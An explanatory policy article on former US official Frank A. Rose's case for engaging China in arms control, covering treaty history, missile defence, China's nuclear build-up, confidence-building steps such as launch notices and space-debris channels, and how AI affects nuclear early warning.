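# Frank A. Rose on engaging China in arms control on AI and emerging technology

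## Who is Frank Rose, and what does he want from arms control with China?

Frank A. Rose is a former American official who headed arms control at the State Department from 2014 to 2017 and was second in command of the US nuclear weapons agency from 2021 to 2024. He argues that any future arms control must include China, since limits on the United States and Russia alone would constrain Washington while leaving Beijing free to build up its arsenal. He expects the work to take years. In *Bringing China into the fold on arms control and strategic stability issues*, published in 2019 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he wrote that engaging China would require "a mix of deterrence and dialogue", with stronger American forces and alliances alongside modest, practical talks.

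In arms control, rivals agree to limit their weapons or how they use them, through anything from binding treaties to informal understandings. Unlike in disarmament, they keep their weapons and remain rivals. Each accepts the limits because it judges that they make it safer.

### Career

Rose came to arms control with China through his work on missile defence and space. According to SpeakerHub's *Biography of Frank Rose*, he was a deputy assistant secretary of state from 2009 to 2014. As the main US negotiator for placing missile defences abroad, he negotiated basing agreements with Poland, Romania and Turkey. He also set up talks on space security with several governments, including China's. In Just Security's *The Future of Arms Control* (2025), he recalled that one of his first priorities after his promotion to Assistant Secretary was a broader dialogue with China on strategic stability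 and outer space. He reorganised his bureau to give more attention to China, nuclear deterrence, space and cyber weapons.

Rose left government in 2017. He worked for a year at the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre for military space, and then spent three years at Brookings. In 2021 he joined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs, builds and maintains American nuclear warheads and works against nuclear proliferation. The agency had about 60,000 people and a budget of about $24 billion, most of it for weapons.

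Rose also worked on arms control at NNSA. In *Delivering on Nuclear Deterrence*, a March 2024 Brookings talk, he called major agreements with Russia and China "likely unattainable in the near future" but said that NNSA was preparing for when they became possible. Its Arms Control Advancement Initiative funded research on monitoring and verification, a site at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas where engineers could test equipment on warheads and realistic stand-ins, work with other countries, and training for new experts. Rose did not want the United States to lose its arms control skills the way it had lost its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores that trigger thermonuclear weapons. The country had once stopped making pits and then found the ability hard to recover.

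In July 2024 he founded Chevalier Strategic Advisors, a consultancy that works on "the intersection of geopolitics and defense technology", according to his author page at Just Security. It advises clients on defence-industry deals and relations with governments. He may therefore have a commercial interest in the military spending he recommends, though he was already recommending much the same in 2019.

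### The treaties that left China out

The United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear arms control between themselves. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, their first on long-range nuclear forces, had a five-year term. They signed SALT II in 1979. It never took legal effect, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. START I, in force from December 1994, brought deep cuts in long-range forces that each side could verify.

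Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev signed New START, the last of these treaties, in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, Devyatkin (2026) writes in a brief for the Quincy Institute, another Washington think tank. Once a country took a warhead off its missile and put it into storage, the warhead no longer counted, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?* (2026), an analysis from a security studies centre at Stanford University. The treaty also did not limit Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

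In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never properly resumed, and in 2023 Russia stopped the required data exchanges in response to American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its numerical limits for one more year, without verification, but the United States did not accept. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and a day later his under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, said that the United States would try to bring China into the discussions.

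No successor had appeared by November 2026, when Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). There had been some diplomatic movement, though. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to let each other visit nuclear sites. In November, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, published an expert's reaction to the first summit of the United States, Russia and China.

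China was not a party to the INF Treaty or New START, and Rose considered this a serious defect in both, though it weakened them in different ways. The INF Treaty barred the United States from deploying the kind of missile that China was building in large numbers to threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Rose pointed out that even if Russia had returned to compliance, China could still have deployed thousands of these missiles. In 2026 he went further and wrote that China's freedom from the treaty's limits had helped cause its collapse.

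New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, could reasonably ignore China while China had only a few hundred warheads. In 2019 Rose thought that adding China to the treaty was impractical, because the arsenals were so unequal and Chinese officials had made clear that they would not join. China's build-up has since changed his view of how long the United States can accept a purely bilateral limit, but the arsenals remain unequal. CISAC puts the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads, the Russian at 4,300 and the Chinese at 600. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have generally rested on equal limits, and nobody has worked out what would replace that principle among three countries when one has far fewer warheads than the others.

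Rose reads this history as a warning against nostalgia. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026), an explainer by political scientists, described the end of New START as the close of nearly half a century of bilateral treaties. In Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, from late February 2026, Rose called a similar claim historically inaccurate because, he wrote, no binding and verifiable treaty governed strategic nuclear forces from the late 1970s until 1994. The disagreement is partly about which treaties count. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, was in force throughout those years, but Rose sets it aside as a narrow bargain about one category of system. His larger argument does not depend on the exact dates. The deepest cuts came when the Cold War was ending, and he concludes that treaties "follow geopolitics; they do not override it". If he is right, a well-drafted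 treaty will not persuade China to join while its rivalry with the United States gives it no reason to.

### What "strategic stability" means with China

Much of what Rose wants to discuss with Beijing falls under strategic stability, a term that usually describes a condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. During the Cold War, many people equated it with mutual assured destruction, in which each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, so neither could gain by striking first.

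In December 2014, Rose told students at the Johns Hopkins-Nanjing Center that strategic stability was "difficult to define", particularly for China and the Asia-Pacific (Rose 2014, *Strategic Stability in East Asia*). He found the Cold War definition too narrow for the United States and China, which had so many shared interests. He said strategic stability now covered "much more than just nuclear relations" and the two governments viewed it differently, so he proposed that they start by explaining to each other what they meant by it. The United States was willing to discuss missile defence, space, long-range conventional strike and nuclear weapons.

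The list is this long for a military reason. A country with a small arsenal has to consider how many of its missiles would survive a first strike and then get past the other side's defences. Accurate conventional weapons affect how many would survive, and missile defences affect how many would get through. An attack on satellites could leave either side unsure whether a strike was under way. Counting warheads doesn't measure any of these effects. But the broad definition gives negotiators no obvious place to start and no simple test of whether they have succeeded.

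Rose has kept the broad definition, but his description of the relationship has hardened. In Nanjing he called it competitive and "not adversarial". By February 2026 he was writing of the need to deter Russia and China, "two near-peer nuclear adversaries", at the same time.

### What he has written

His relevant speeches and articles run over more than eleven years:

- December 2014: the Nanjing speech, on nuclear policy, missile defence and space as parts of a stable relationship with China.
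- 2018: testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on Russian and Chinese nuclear modernisation, with a warning about anti-satellite and cyber weapons.
- 2019: the Brookings article, his first full statement of the case for deterrence and dialogue.
- 2020: a Brookings paper on China in outer space.
- March 2024: the Brookings talk as NNSA's second in command, on preparing for arms control while no one is negotiating.
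- Mid-2025: *The Future of Arms Control*, his plan for a framework to replace the Cold War treaties.
- Autumn 2025: Just Security's *Trump’s Nuclear Testing Remark Was a Signal — Not a Strategy*, which sets out his case against a return to explosive nuclear tests.
- January 2026: Just Security's *Trump Is Right About Greenland — Wrong About How to Secure It*, on missile warning and Arctic defence, with little bearing on arms control.
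- February 2026: *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, on arms control after New START.

Since leaving government, he has also written on related subjects. For the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he defended AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. He and Franklin C. Miller proposed moving nuclear weapons work out of the Energy Department in *President Trump should secure America’s nuclear future*.

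### The four objectives

Rose begins the 2025 plan by asking what arms control is for, a question he thinks American governments have neglected. He gives four objectives: to protect the United States from strategic attack, enhance deterrence, defend allies and partners from coercion or aggression, and prevent miscalculations that could start a war.

Rose treats arms control as a tool of defence policy. He accepts that reductions may still be valuable, but smaller arsenals are not among his goals, and he would consider a treaty a failure if it cut warheads but left an ally more exposed. On that basis, he faults Obama for being too attached to further reductions while threats grew, Trump for dismantling the old arms control structure in his first term without a credible plan to replace it, and Biden for missing the chance to conduct a fundamental review. Rose served under both Obama and Biden.

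The same standard explains why Rose, who supports arms control, calls for more weapons first. He wrote in 2025 that the United States may have to "build up" before it can "build down", because he doubts that Russia or China will negotiate until American deployments put pressure on them. To deal with China, he called in his 2019 article for new nuclear submarines, bombers and missiles; satellites and computer networks that are harder to disable; more conventional strike weapons on ships and aircraft in Asia; and closer alliances. He also saw a military case for ground-launched missiles, which the end of the INF Treaty had just made lawful, but doubted that any ally would agree to host them.

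His objectives can conflict. Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, is meant to serve the first, but Russia and China see it as a threat to their deterrents. Rose finds it hard to imagine progress on arms control that does not address American missile defence. He suggests that Washington might limit or forgo space-based interceptors in return for Russian and Chinese concessions. He does not rank the four objectives, so it is unclear how much protection he would give up to lower the risk of miscalculation.

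Rose rarely mentions AI in these works. He did not mention it in Nanjing, and in 2019 he gave anti-satellite and cyber weapons as his examples of emerging technologies. In the 2024 talk he named AI once, in a list of fields in which the US national laboratories do leading research. He connects it to arms control only in mid-2025, in three sentences of *The Future of Arms Control*, each of which lists it with cyber capabilities. In that work he calls for future frameworks to consider how emerging technologies affect nuclear command and early warning, but he proposes no limit on military AI and no separate talks with China about it. His three later articles for Just Security do not mention AI.

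## Why does Rose think China stays out of nuclear arms control?

Rose mostly attributes China's refusal to the weakness of its nuclear force. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, and it could not be sure that enough of them would survive an attack. It therefore concentrated on making its force harder to destroy and declined to join a treaty between two much larger nuclear powers. Rose never set this out as one argument, but most of it is in his 2018 testimony to Congress and in the 2019 article, which repeats parts of the testimony almost word for word.

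### The explanation of 2018 and 2019

In *Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals*, Rose (2018) put China's stockpile at about 270 warheads and the active American stockpile at about 4,000. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was more than five times China's entire stockpile, so the treaty would have let China build more warheads without requiring it to cut any. Rose supported the Trump administration's aim of including China in some future framework, but not in New START.

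In both years he also found no evidence that China sought parity with the United States or anything beyond a "minimum deterrent", a force just large enough to threaten unacceptable retaliation. China was adding truck-mounted intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are harder to find than missiles in fixed silos, and developing longer-range missiles for submarines. Both would help its forces survive a first strike. Rose told Congress that he was "much less concerned" about China's nuclear forces than about Russia's behaviour. His main worry was China's drive for conventional superiority in the western Pacific.

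The survival of its nuclear forces matters so much to China partly because of its no-first-use policy. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. To keep this promise, it would have to withstand a nuclear attack before it could retaliate with its own weapons. Rose accepted in 2018 that the policy still held, and in 2019 he added the Pentagon's caution that its exceptions were unclear.

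Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the regime's survival. But Kristensen and colleagues, who track nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, see little evidence that the government has departed from its no-first-use policy.

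### How missile defence leads a small nuclear power to build more

Missile defence threatens a small arsenal far more than a large one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each. A rival's first strike would destroy 80 of them, and the rival's defences can stop 15 incoming warheads. Twenty missiles survive, and five warheads get through. As a formula:

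warheads that arrive = missiles × share that survive × warheads per missile − warheads the defence can stop

If the rival improves its defences to stop 30 warheads, nothing gets through, and the country loses its second-strike capability even though its own forces have not changed. A country with 1,000 such missiles would be barely affected, since 170 warheads would get through instead of 185.

The smaller country can recover by hiding its missiles better. If 35 survive instead of 20, five warheads get through again. It can also build 75 more missiles, since 35 of 175 would survive at the old rate. Or it can use MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. With three warheads on each missile, the 20 surviving missiles carry 60 warheads, and 30 get through without the country building more missiles.

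The rival sees this as an increase from 100 warheads to 300. MIRVs on land-based missiles also give each side a reason to fire first, since one incoming warhead can destroy three on the ground. Rose considers heavy land-based missiles with MIRVs destabilising, and in 2025 he suggested that a future framework might limit them. By his account, American defences push China towards a type of weapon that he wants arms control to restrain.

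American defences are nowhere near this effective against China today. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, which Chinese missiles could easily overwhelm, CISAC notes, and Beijing worries more about what Washington may build later. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025), a China analyst at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports the common expert view that adding missiles and decoys is much cheaper than defending against them. But this cost advantage shrinks if a first strike destroys most of the added missiles. In the example above, the country needs five more single-warhead missiles to offset each extra warhead the defence can stop.

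### How Rose's view of missile defence changed

Speaking for the US government in Nanjing in 2014, Rose acknowledged China's fear that missile defence would undermine its deterrent and replied, "We disagree with this assessment." He traced the American programme to North Korea's launch of a long-range missile over Japan in 1998 and described it as a limited response to a growing threat. He argued that regional defences could calm a crisis by reducing the urge to strike first. He pointed out that China was exploring missile defences of its own.

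In 2018 Rose told Congress that missile defence was most likely the reason for China's decision to put MIRVs on some of its ICBMs, a point he repeated in his Brookings article a year later. Patricia Kim of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, testified at the same hearing that the United States had more influence than anyone else over the course of China's nuclear modernisation, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Russian and Chinese Nuclear Arsenals* (2018). Rose said he was in "general agreement" with the other witnesses' description of the threat.

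In his 2014 Nanjing speech, Rose denied that American defences undermined China's deterrent. He later explained why China acted as if they did, which doesn't contradict the speech outright. But whether China's fear is justified matters much less in a negotiation once Chinese planners are building missiles in response.

Golden Dome has also weakened the old assurance about North Korea, because Trump wants it to defeat attacks by China and Russia. In Just Security in 2025, Rose wrote that Trump probably had the political standing at home to trade limits on space-based interceptors for Russian and Chinese concessions, if he wanted a deal as part of his legacy. Rose did not name the concessions, but limits on heavy missiles with MIRVs, which he suggests elsewhere in the article, would be an obvious candidate.

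*A New Era*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes negotiating over missile defence and space as a "non-starter" for the United States, perhaps even more so since Golden Dome. It leaves open whether this or any later administration would give up part of that system for a nuclear agreement.

### Did China stop at a minimum deterrent?

Rose's 2019 judgement about China's ambitions was a poor guide to what came next. In the same article, he quoted as a dissenting view the forecast of Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, that China would "at least double" its stockpile over the next decade. The stockpile has already more than doubled. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has 620 now. Kristensen and colleagues also estimate 620, as does the Stockholm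 International Peace Research Institute, according to Choi (2026) in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. Since March 2020, China has also been building 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in three desert fields.

Rose had some reason for doubt in 2019, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. Work on the new silo fields also began only after Rose's article came out. But Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, writes that China's leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, before both the testimony and the article. Rose described the public evidence fairly, but it did not show how China's arsenal would grow.

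Rose has been right about parity so far. China's 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the current expansion will close the gap. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it reported in 2025 that production had slowed. To reach 1,000, China would have to add warheads at nearly twice its average rate since 2019. Rose's 2025 article also cites a projection of up to 1,500 by 2035, which the Pentagon had left out of its 2023 and 2024 reports.

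Beijing has never attached a number to "minimum deterrent", so whether China still has one depends on what the phrase means. If the minimum is whatever China needs to retaliate after a first strike, it rises each time American defences or precision weapons improve. Rose allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that any large expansion would depend on "strategic circumstances", especially on whether China believed its second strike was secure. That is sensible, but so broad that almost any build-up would fit it.

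A change in how China plans to use its weapons would be better evidence against him, and there are some signs of one. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. It also thinks China is probably developing low-yield weapons for regional strikes. But Kristensen and colleagues think China still stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, and that the silos and early-warning satellites could serve its existing strategy of retaliation.

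China's heavy reliance on building more missiles also complicates Rose's emphasis on MIRVs. China's DF-5B missile can carry up to five warheads and its DF-41 up to three, but the Pentagon says that the missiles in the new silos belong to the DF-31 class, to which Kristensen and colleagues attribute one warhead each. Kristensen and colleagues think China built the silos for several reasons, including missile defence, fear of a first strike, improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals, and national prestige.

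Analysts also disagree about why the build-up came when it did. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) pointed out that China had worried about missile defence and precision weapons for decades without massively expanding its arsenal. It attributed the change to a new calculation by China's leaders as disputes with Western countries grew. Zhang argues that China had built its earlier force against the Soviet Union. That force could barely retaliate against the United States, but this mattered little until Beijing came to see Washington as its main adversary after 2011. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) still found experts divided between those who saw a response to American weapons and those who saw a more ambitious political agenda. Rose's proposed trade depends on which explanation is right. Limits on interceptors could slow the build-up if fear of American defences drives it, but they would achieve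 much less if China's leaders want a larger arsenal for its own sake.

### "Build up" before "build down"

The plan to add American weapons first is harder to reconcile with Rose's diagnosis. His precedent for using new deployments to bring rivals into negotiations is Europe in the 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO began deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles in response in 1983. The Soviets walked out of the talks, returned in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. The United States had something to give up in the negotiations because it had deployed missiles of its own.

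Rose's own testimony weakens the comparison. In 2018 he told Congress that the Soviet Union pursued nuclear reductions mainly because easing tensions with the United States would let it spend more on its civilian economy. The new missiles may have added pressure, but Moscow already had a reason to want a deal. It also negotiated as a nuclear equal, which China could not do.

Critics can use Rose's account of Chinese motives against him. If China is building more nuclear weapons because it doubts it could retaliate after a first strike, American weapons that deepen this doubt will lead it to build more missiles and perhaps to refuse talks. Senator Ed Markey warned that China would treat an American build-up beyond New START's limits as "another excuse" to expand, according to CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means*. Zhang also expects the size of China's force to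 depend heavily on Washington's choices about missile defence and about counterforce weapons, which are designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can launch them.

The idea has already had a small test. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office complained that the United States had deployed ground-based intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific, much as it did in Europe in the 1980s. Beijing demanded an end to such deployments and promised to counter threats to its core interests, but it did not offer to negotiate over the missiles. But Moscow's first reaction in 1983 was no more encouraging, so it is too early to call the approach a failure.

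The best reply to the critics is that restraint has not worked either. China more than doubled its stockpile while New START limited American deployments. CSIS's commentary on the treaty's end calls the American record one of "exceptional restraint" and favours a larger, more varied arsenal together with a new approach to arms control. But China has long complained about missile defence and accurate conventional weapons, which New START did little to limit. The past decade therefore shows that capping American warheads did not stop the Chinese build-up, but it does not show what limits on missile defence might have done.

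A build-up does not necessarily threaten China's deterrent. Since 2018, Rose has recommended making satellites and computer networks harder to disable, which would not put any Chinese missiles at risk. He also recommends more conventional strike weapons in Asia, which might put them at risk. He does not discuss how differently Beijing might react to the two measures, although his explanation of Chinese behaviour suggests the difference matters.

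### Beijing's terms for joining

China's official conditions reverse the order of Rose's plan. In its 2025 white paper, its first on arms control in twenty years, China repeated its no-first-use pledge and said that it keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security". It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" first, in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding way. The other nuclear states would join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China did not specify how deep the cuts must be, so it can keep postponing its own participation. It listed missile penetration and survivability among the capabilities it is improving, which fits Rose's account of its worries.

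Rose says little about secrecy, which China specialists treat as a major reason for China's reluctance to join nuclear arms control. Wu (2025) argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times* that China, as the weaker side, has developed its own tradition of arms control, in which building military strength comes before reassuring rivals and secrecy is important. Secrecy helps protect a small force, because inspections that reveal where missiles are could also help an enemy target them. Verification is therefore riskier for China than for the United States or Russia. In the white paper, Beijing accordingly treats openness about its intentions as the most useful form of transparency and insists that nuclear transparency must be voluntary.

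China was also suspicious of arms control as early as 1964. When it tested its first bomb that year, its government called the previous year's Partial Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" by states that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly (Rust, 2025, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*). Drawing on Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Rust argues that China's nuclear build-up could make it more willing to talk. A government confident that its missiles would survive an attack has less need to hide everything about them and can take more interest in preventing accidents and misunderstandings.

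Wu and Rust agree with Rose that talks may follow a build-up, but they mean a Chinese build-up rather than an American one. If they are right, an American build-up that made Chinese forces vulnerable again could delay the talks Rose wants it to bring about. Rust wants Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability instead, accepting that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. He does not expect this to produce a three-way limit on warheads, because he doubts China will ever deploy as many as New START allowed.

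Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment is closer to Rose on timing. In *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, Zhao (2020) saw no chance that Beijing would change its position within a year but expected its interests to move towards arms control over time. He also argued that staying out had hurt China. Russia had complained in the mid-2000s that the INF Treaty restricted its missiles while China and others built theirs freely. If Beijing had addressed that complaint, Zhao wrote, Moscow would have had one less reason to develop the missile that led the United States to leave the treaty. The treaty's collapse left China with a larger security problem. China may therefore come to want some limits for its own protection. Rose gives this motive little attention in his argument about imposing costs.

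None of these specialists expects China to accept a cap on its warheads soon. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) compared the white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and concluded that Beijing will keep resisting limits on its growing nuclear forces. She found that the biggest change was a new chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, where Beijing wants to help write the rules. Beijing calls for an international framework on military AI and for humans to keep control of such systems at all times.

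## Why start with norms and technical talks, and would that work for AI?

China refuses to limit its nuclear forces, so Rose starts with norms and technical talks, which it can join without doing so. In April 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would try to bring China into a future arms control framework. Rose agreed with the aim, but in his Brookings article that year he saw little sign of preparation. He wrote that nothing happens quickly with China on arms control, and that Washington had not put in the time needed. He wanted the groundwork to begin, especially on emerging technologies.

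Rose therefore paired the military build-up he proposed with six small diplomatic steps. None would require China to give up any weapons, and he conceded that some might not be achievable.

### The six steps of 2019

The first item on the list was strategic stability talks between the two governments, where each could explain its nuclear policy and its fears about the other's. The State Department proposed such a dialogue in December 2019. Such talks are easy to break off. In July 2024, China ended bilateral talks on nuclear risk reduction, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

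In May 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". According to the Chinese state news agency's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), they agreed at their November meeting to draw up an action plan for it. But Davenport points out that the Chinese phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, so the plan could leave weapons out entirely.

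Rose also wanted each country to tell the other before it launched a ballistic missile. Early-warning sensors can detect a launch but cannot show its purpose, so advance notice makes it less likely that anyone mistakes a test for an attack. The countries would need a channel for these notices, so a further step would be to link the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that exchanges arms control notices with other governments, to a similar Chinese body.

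Neither idea depended on New START. Both matter more if the Pentagon is right that China is moving towards launch on warning, because Chinese commanders would then have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

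The expiry of New START has ended only one of the six steps outright, inviting China to observe an inspection under the treaty. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to check declared numbers of missiles and warheads. Chinese observers could have seen how much a visit revealed and what the host could keep hidden, without China opening any of its own bases. Inspections stopped in 2020, soon after Rose's article. In October 2026 the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which would require much more of China.

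Rose's last step, talks among the United States, Russia and China or all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, has reached the level of national leaders. An American official said in April 2026 that Washington had given detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing to Russia, China and the wider group of five, though diplomats could not confirm to Davenport's magazine that a written version existed. AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

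In AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, said the Shenzhen meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. Rose had imagined officials laying the groundwork for an agreement over years. Instead, the leaders met first, and most of that groundwork still has to be done.

The remaining step was to negotiate norms for outer space, where Rose could point to some progress under Obama.

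### How debris opened a channel to Beijing

Debris endangers every country's satellites. According to Rose's *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space* (2020), the United States was tracking about 26,000 objects of 10 cm or more in orbit in 2020, and fewer than one in ten was a working satellite. As many as 600,000 smaller pieces were impossible to track but could still do significant damage, because debris travels at about 28,000 km an hour. China made the problem much worse in 2007, when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites in an anti-satellite test and left more than 3,000 large fragments. Debris from that test has come close to China's own satellites hundreds of times.

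The US military warns satellite operators around the world, free of charge, when a collision looks possible. Until 2015 its warnings to China went through the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which Rose called "not the most effective way" to share them. A warning helps only if it reaches the satellite's operators in time for them to move it. In 2015 the two governments set up a direct link between the US Joint Space Operations Center and the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking.

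Wider discussions followed at the first US–China Space Security Talks in May 2016 and the second in Beijing that December. Officials discussed debris, as well as how to build confidence and lower the risk of miscalculation in space. Between the two meetings, both governments promised to intensify their cooperation on debris. Rose described the fact sheet recording this promise as an example of "a certain level" of progress, not a major development.

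The order of events fits Rose's method, since a narrow exchange of useful data came a year before talks about military risks. But the link required little of either side, because the United States already gave the same warnings to everyone and China only had to receive them.

In 2020 Rose found no public sign that the more ambitious Space Security Talks had continued after 2016, although a senior State Department official had discussed space security in Beijing in June 2019. A separate dialogue on civil space projects met again in November 2017. Rose blamed the Trump administration for neglecting the security talks, so we can't tell from this whether China would have continued them.

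The talks also did not stop China's weapons programmes. In 2015, the same year as the link, China created the Strategic Support Force to combine its space, cyber and electronic warfare. By 2020 Rose was describing a full range of Chinese anti-satellite weapons, including jammers, lasers, cyber weapons, satellites that could attack other satellites, and ground-based missiles.

One norm he suggested was a ban or limit on further debris-creating events. China has a selfish reason to accept it, and other countries could detect violations by tracking the fragments with radar. But a country could obey the norm and still be able to disable a rival's satellites in a war by jamming or hacking them, which creates no debris. This is why Rose's first recommendation in the same paper was stronger deterrence and satellites that are harder to disable.

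American law also limits what Washington can offer China. Since 2011 Congress has restricted NASA's bilateral work with China. By 2020 NASA had to consult the FBI and certify that a project would not harm national security before proceeding. Rose wanted Congress to review the restrictions, because Washington could offer joint civil space projects as a reward for Chinese cooperation. He also warned that China's military controls the country's civil space programme and could benefit from such projects.

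### Political agreements instead of treaties

By 2025 Rose was recommending informal arrangements for arms control in general. In Just Security he wrote that political gridlock at home and the speed of technological change made new binding treaties unlikely. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a political agreement needs no vote, and governments can revise it more easily as weapons change. He admitted that such agreements are "more difficult to enforce, in some cases".

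He gave four examples of non-binding arrangements that had mattered. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime, supplier countries coordinate controls on exports of arms, sensitive technology and missile parts. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 set out principles for relations between the Soviet bloc and the West. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

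Only the Helsinki and Iran agreements were bargains between adversaries, and only the Iran deal put numerical limits on a rival's nuclear activities. It came with detailed inspections, so a political agreement does not have to rest on trust. The deal was fragile, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018, but treaties such as the INF Treaty and New START have not been much more durable.

### What Rose says about AI

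Rose's few remarks on AI and arms control come from the same Just Security article. He writes that AI, cyber capabilities and space-based systems are "not substitutes for nuclear weapons" but increasingly shape the context in which leaders make nuclear decisions. He compares them to anti-satellite attacks, which governments feared during the Cold War because losing satellites could leave them unable to detect incoming nuclear missiles.

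Rose concludes that future frameworks must consider how emerging technologies affect nuclear command and control and early warning, "without necessarily resolving every aspect of their potential use". Elsewhere, he lists AI among the technologies changing how countries think about deterrence and warns that AI and cyber capabilities can "upend deterrence in real time".

He does not explain how AI would do this. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives a fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He considers a machine with authority to launch missiles one of the gravest dangers, but thinks governments understand it well and could prohibit it fairly easily. He thinks they have paid too little attention to the information that reaches the people who decide.

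An AI system outside the nuclear command system, such as one that analyses images or summarises intelligence, may still influence the advice a president receives. Its errors can spread through connected systems, and people under pressure tend to trust machines too much. Leaders may not know that AI played a part. Shanahan also warns that AI could help a country find its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines. That would deepen China's fear of a disarming first strike, which Rose sees as a reason for much of China's nuclear modernisation.

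### Debris and software

Rose has not said whether the space precedent would carry over to AI, so any answer has to be inferred from his method. The United States and China do have a shared interest, since neither wants faulty software to start a nuclear war, but information that both can safely exchange is much harder to find.

Radar can measure the orbit of a piece of debris. The United States can warn China about the debris without revealing how its own weapons work, and China can check the warning with its own sensors. Software, by contrast, can't be seen from outside, so a Chinese officer cannot tell whether an AI model helped produce an alert in an American command post, and engineers could replace the model overnight.

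Suppose the Pentagon discovered that one of its warning systems mistook a certain kind of rocket launch for an attack. If it told China, China could avoid such launches but would also know how to confuse the system. Sending a collision warning carries no comparable risk.

Both governments say very little about AI in nuclear command. In an October 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani found no mention of it in either country's recent AI policies, and could not tell whether this was inattention or deliberate ambiguity. They wrote that both countries had been exploring such uses, but a month earlier Shanahan had reported seeing no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems.

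This makes a norm on military AI harder to rely on than a norm against creating debris, because other countries may never find out that someone has broken the AI norm. Communication channels don't have this problem, since a hotline or a launch notice is useful whatever software the other side runs.

RSIS gives the example of an AI warning system that misclassifies a routine rocket launch as an attack. If China had announced the launch a day earlier, American officers would have a reason to doubt the alarm that didn't depend on the software. Rose proposed launch notices in 2019 without mentioning AI, but they may be the most useful of his six steps for dealing with AI.

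### What the two governments have agreed on AI

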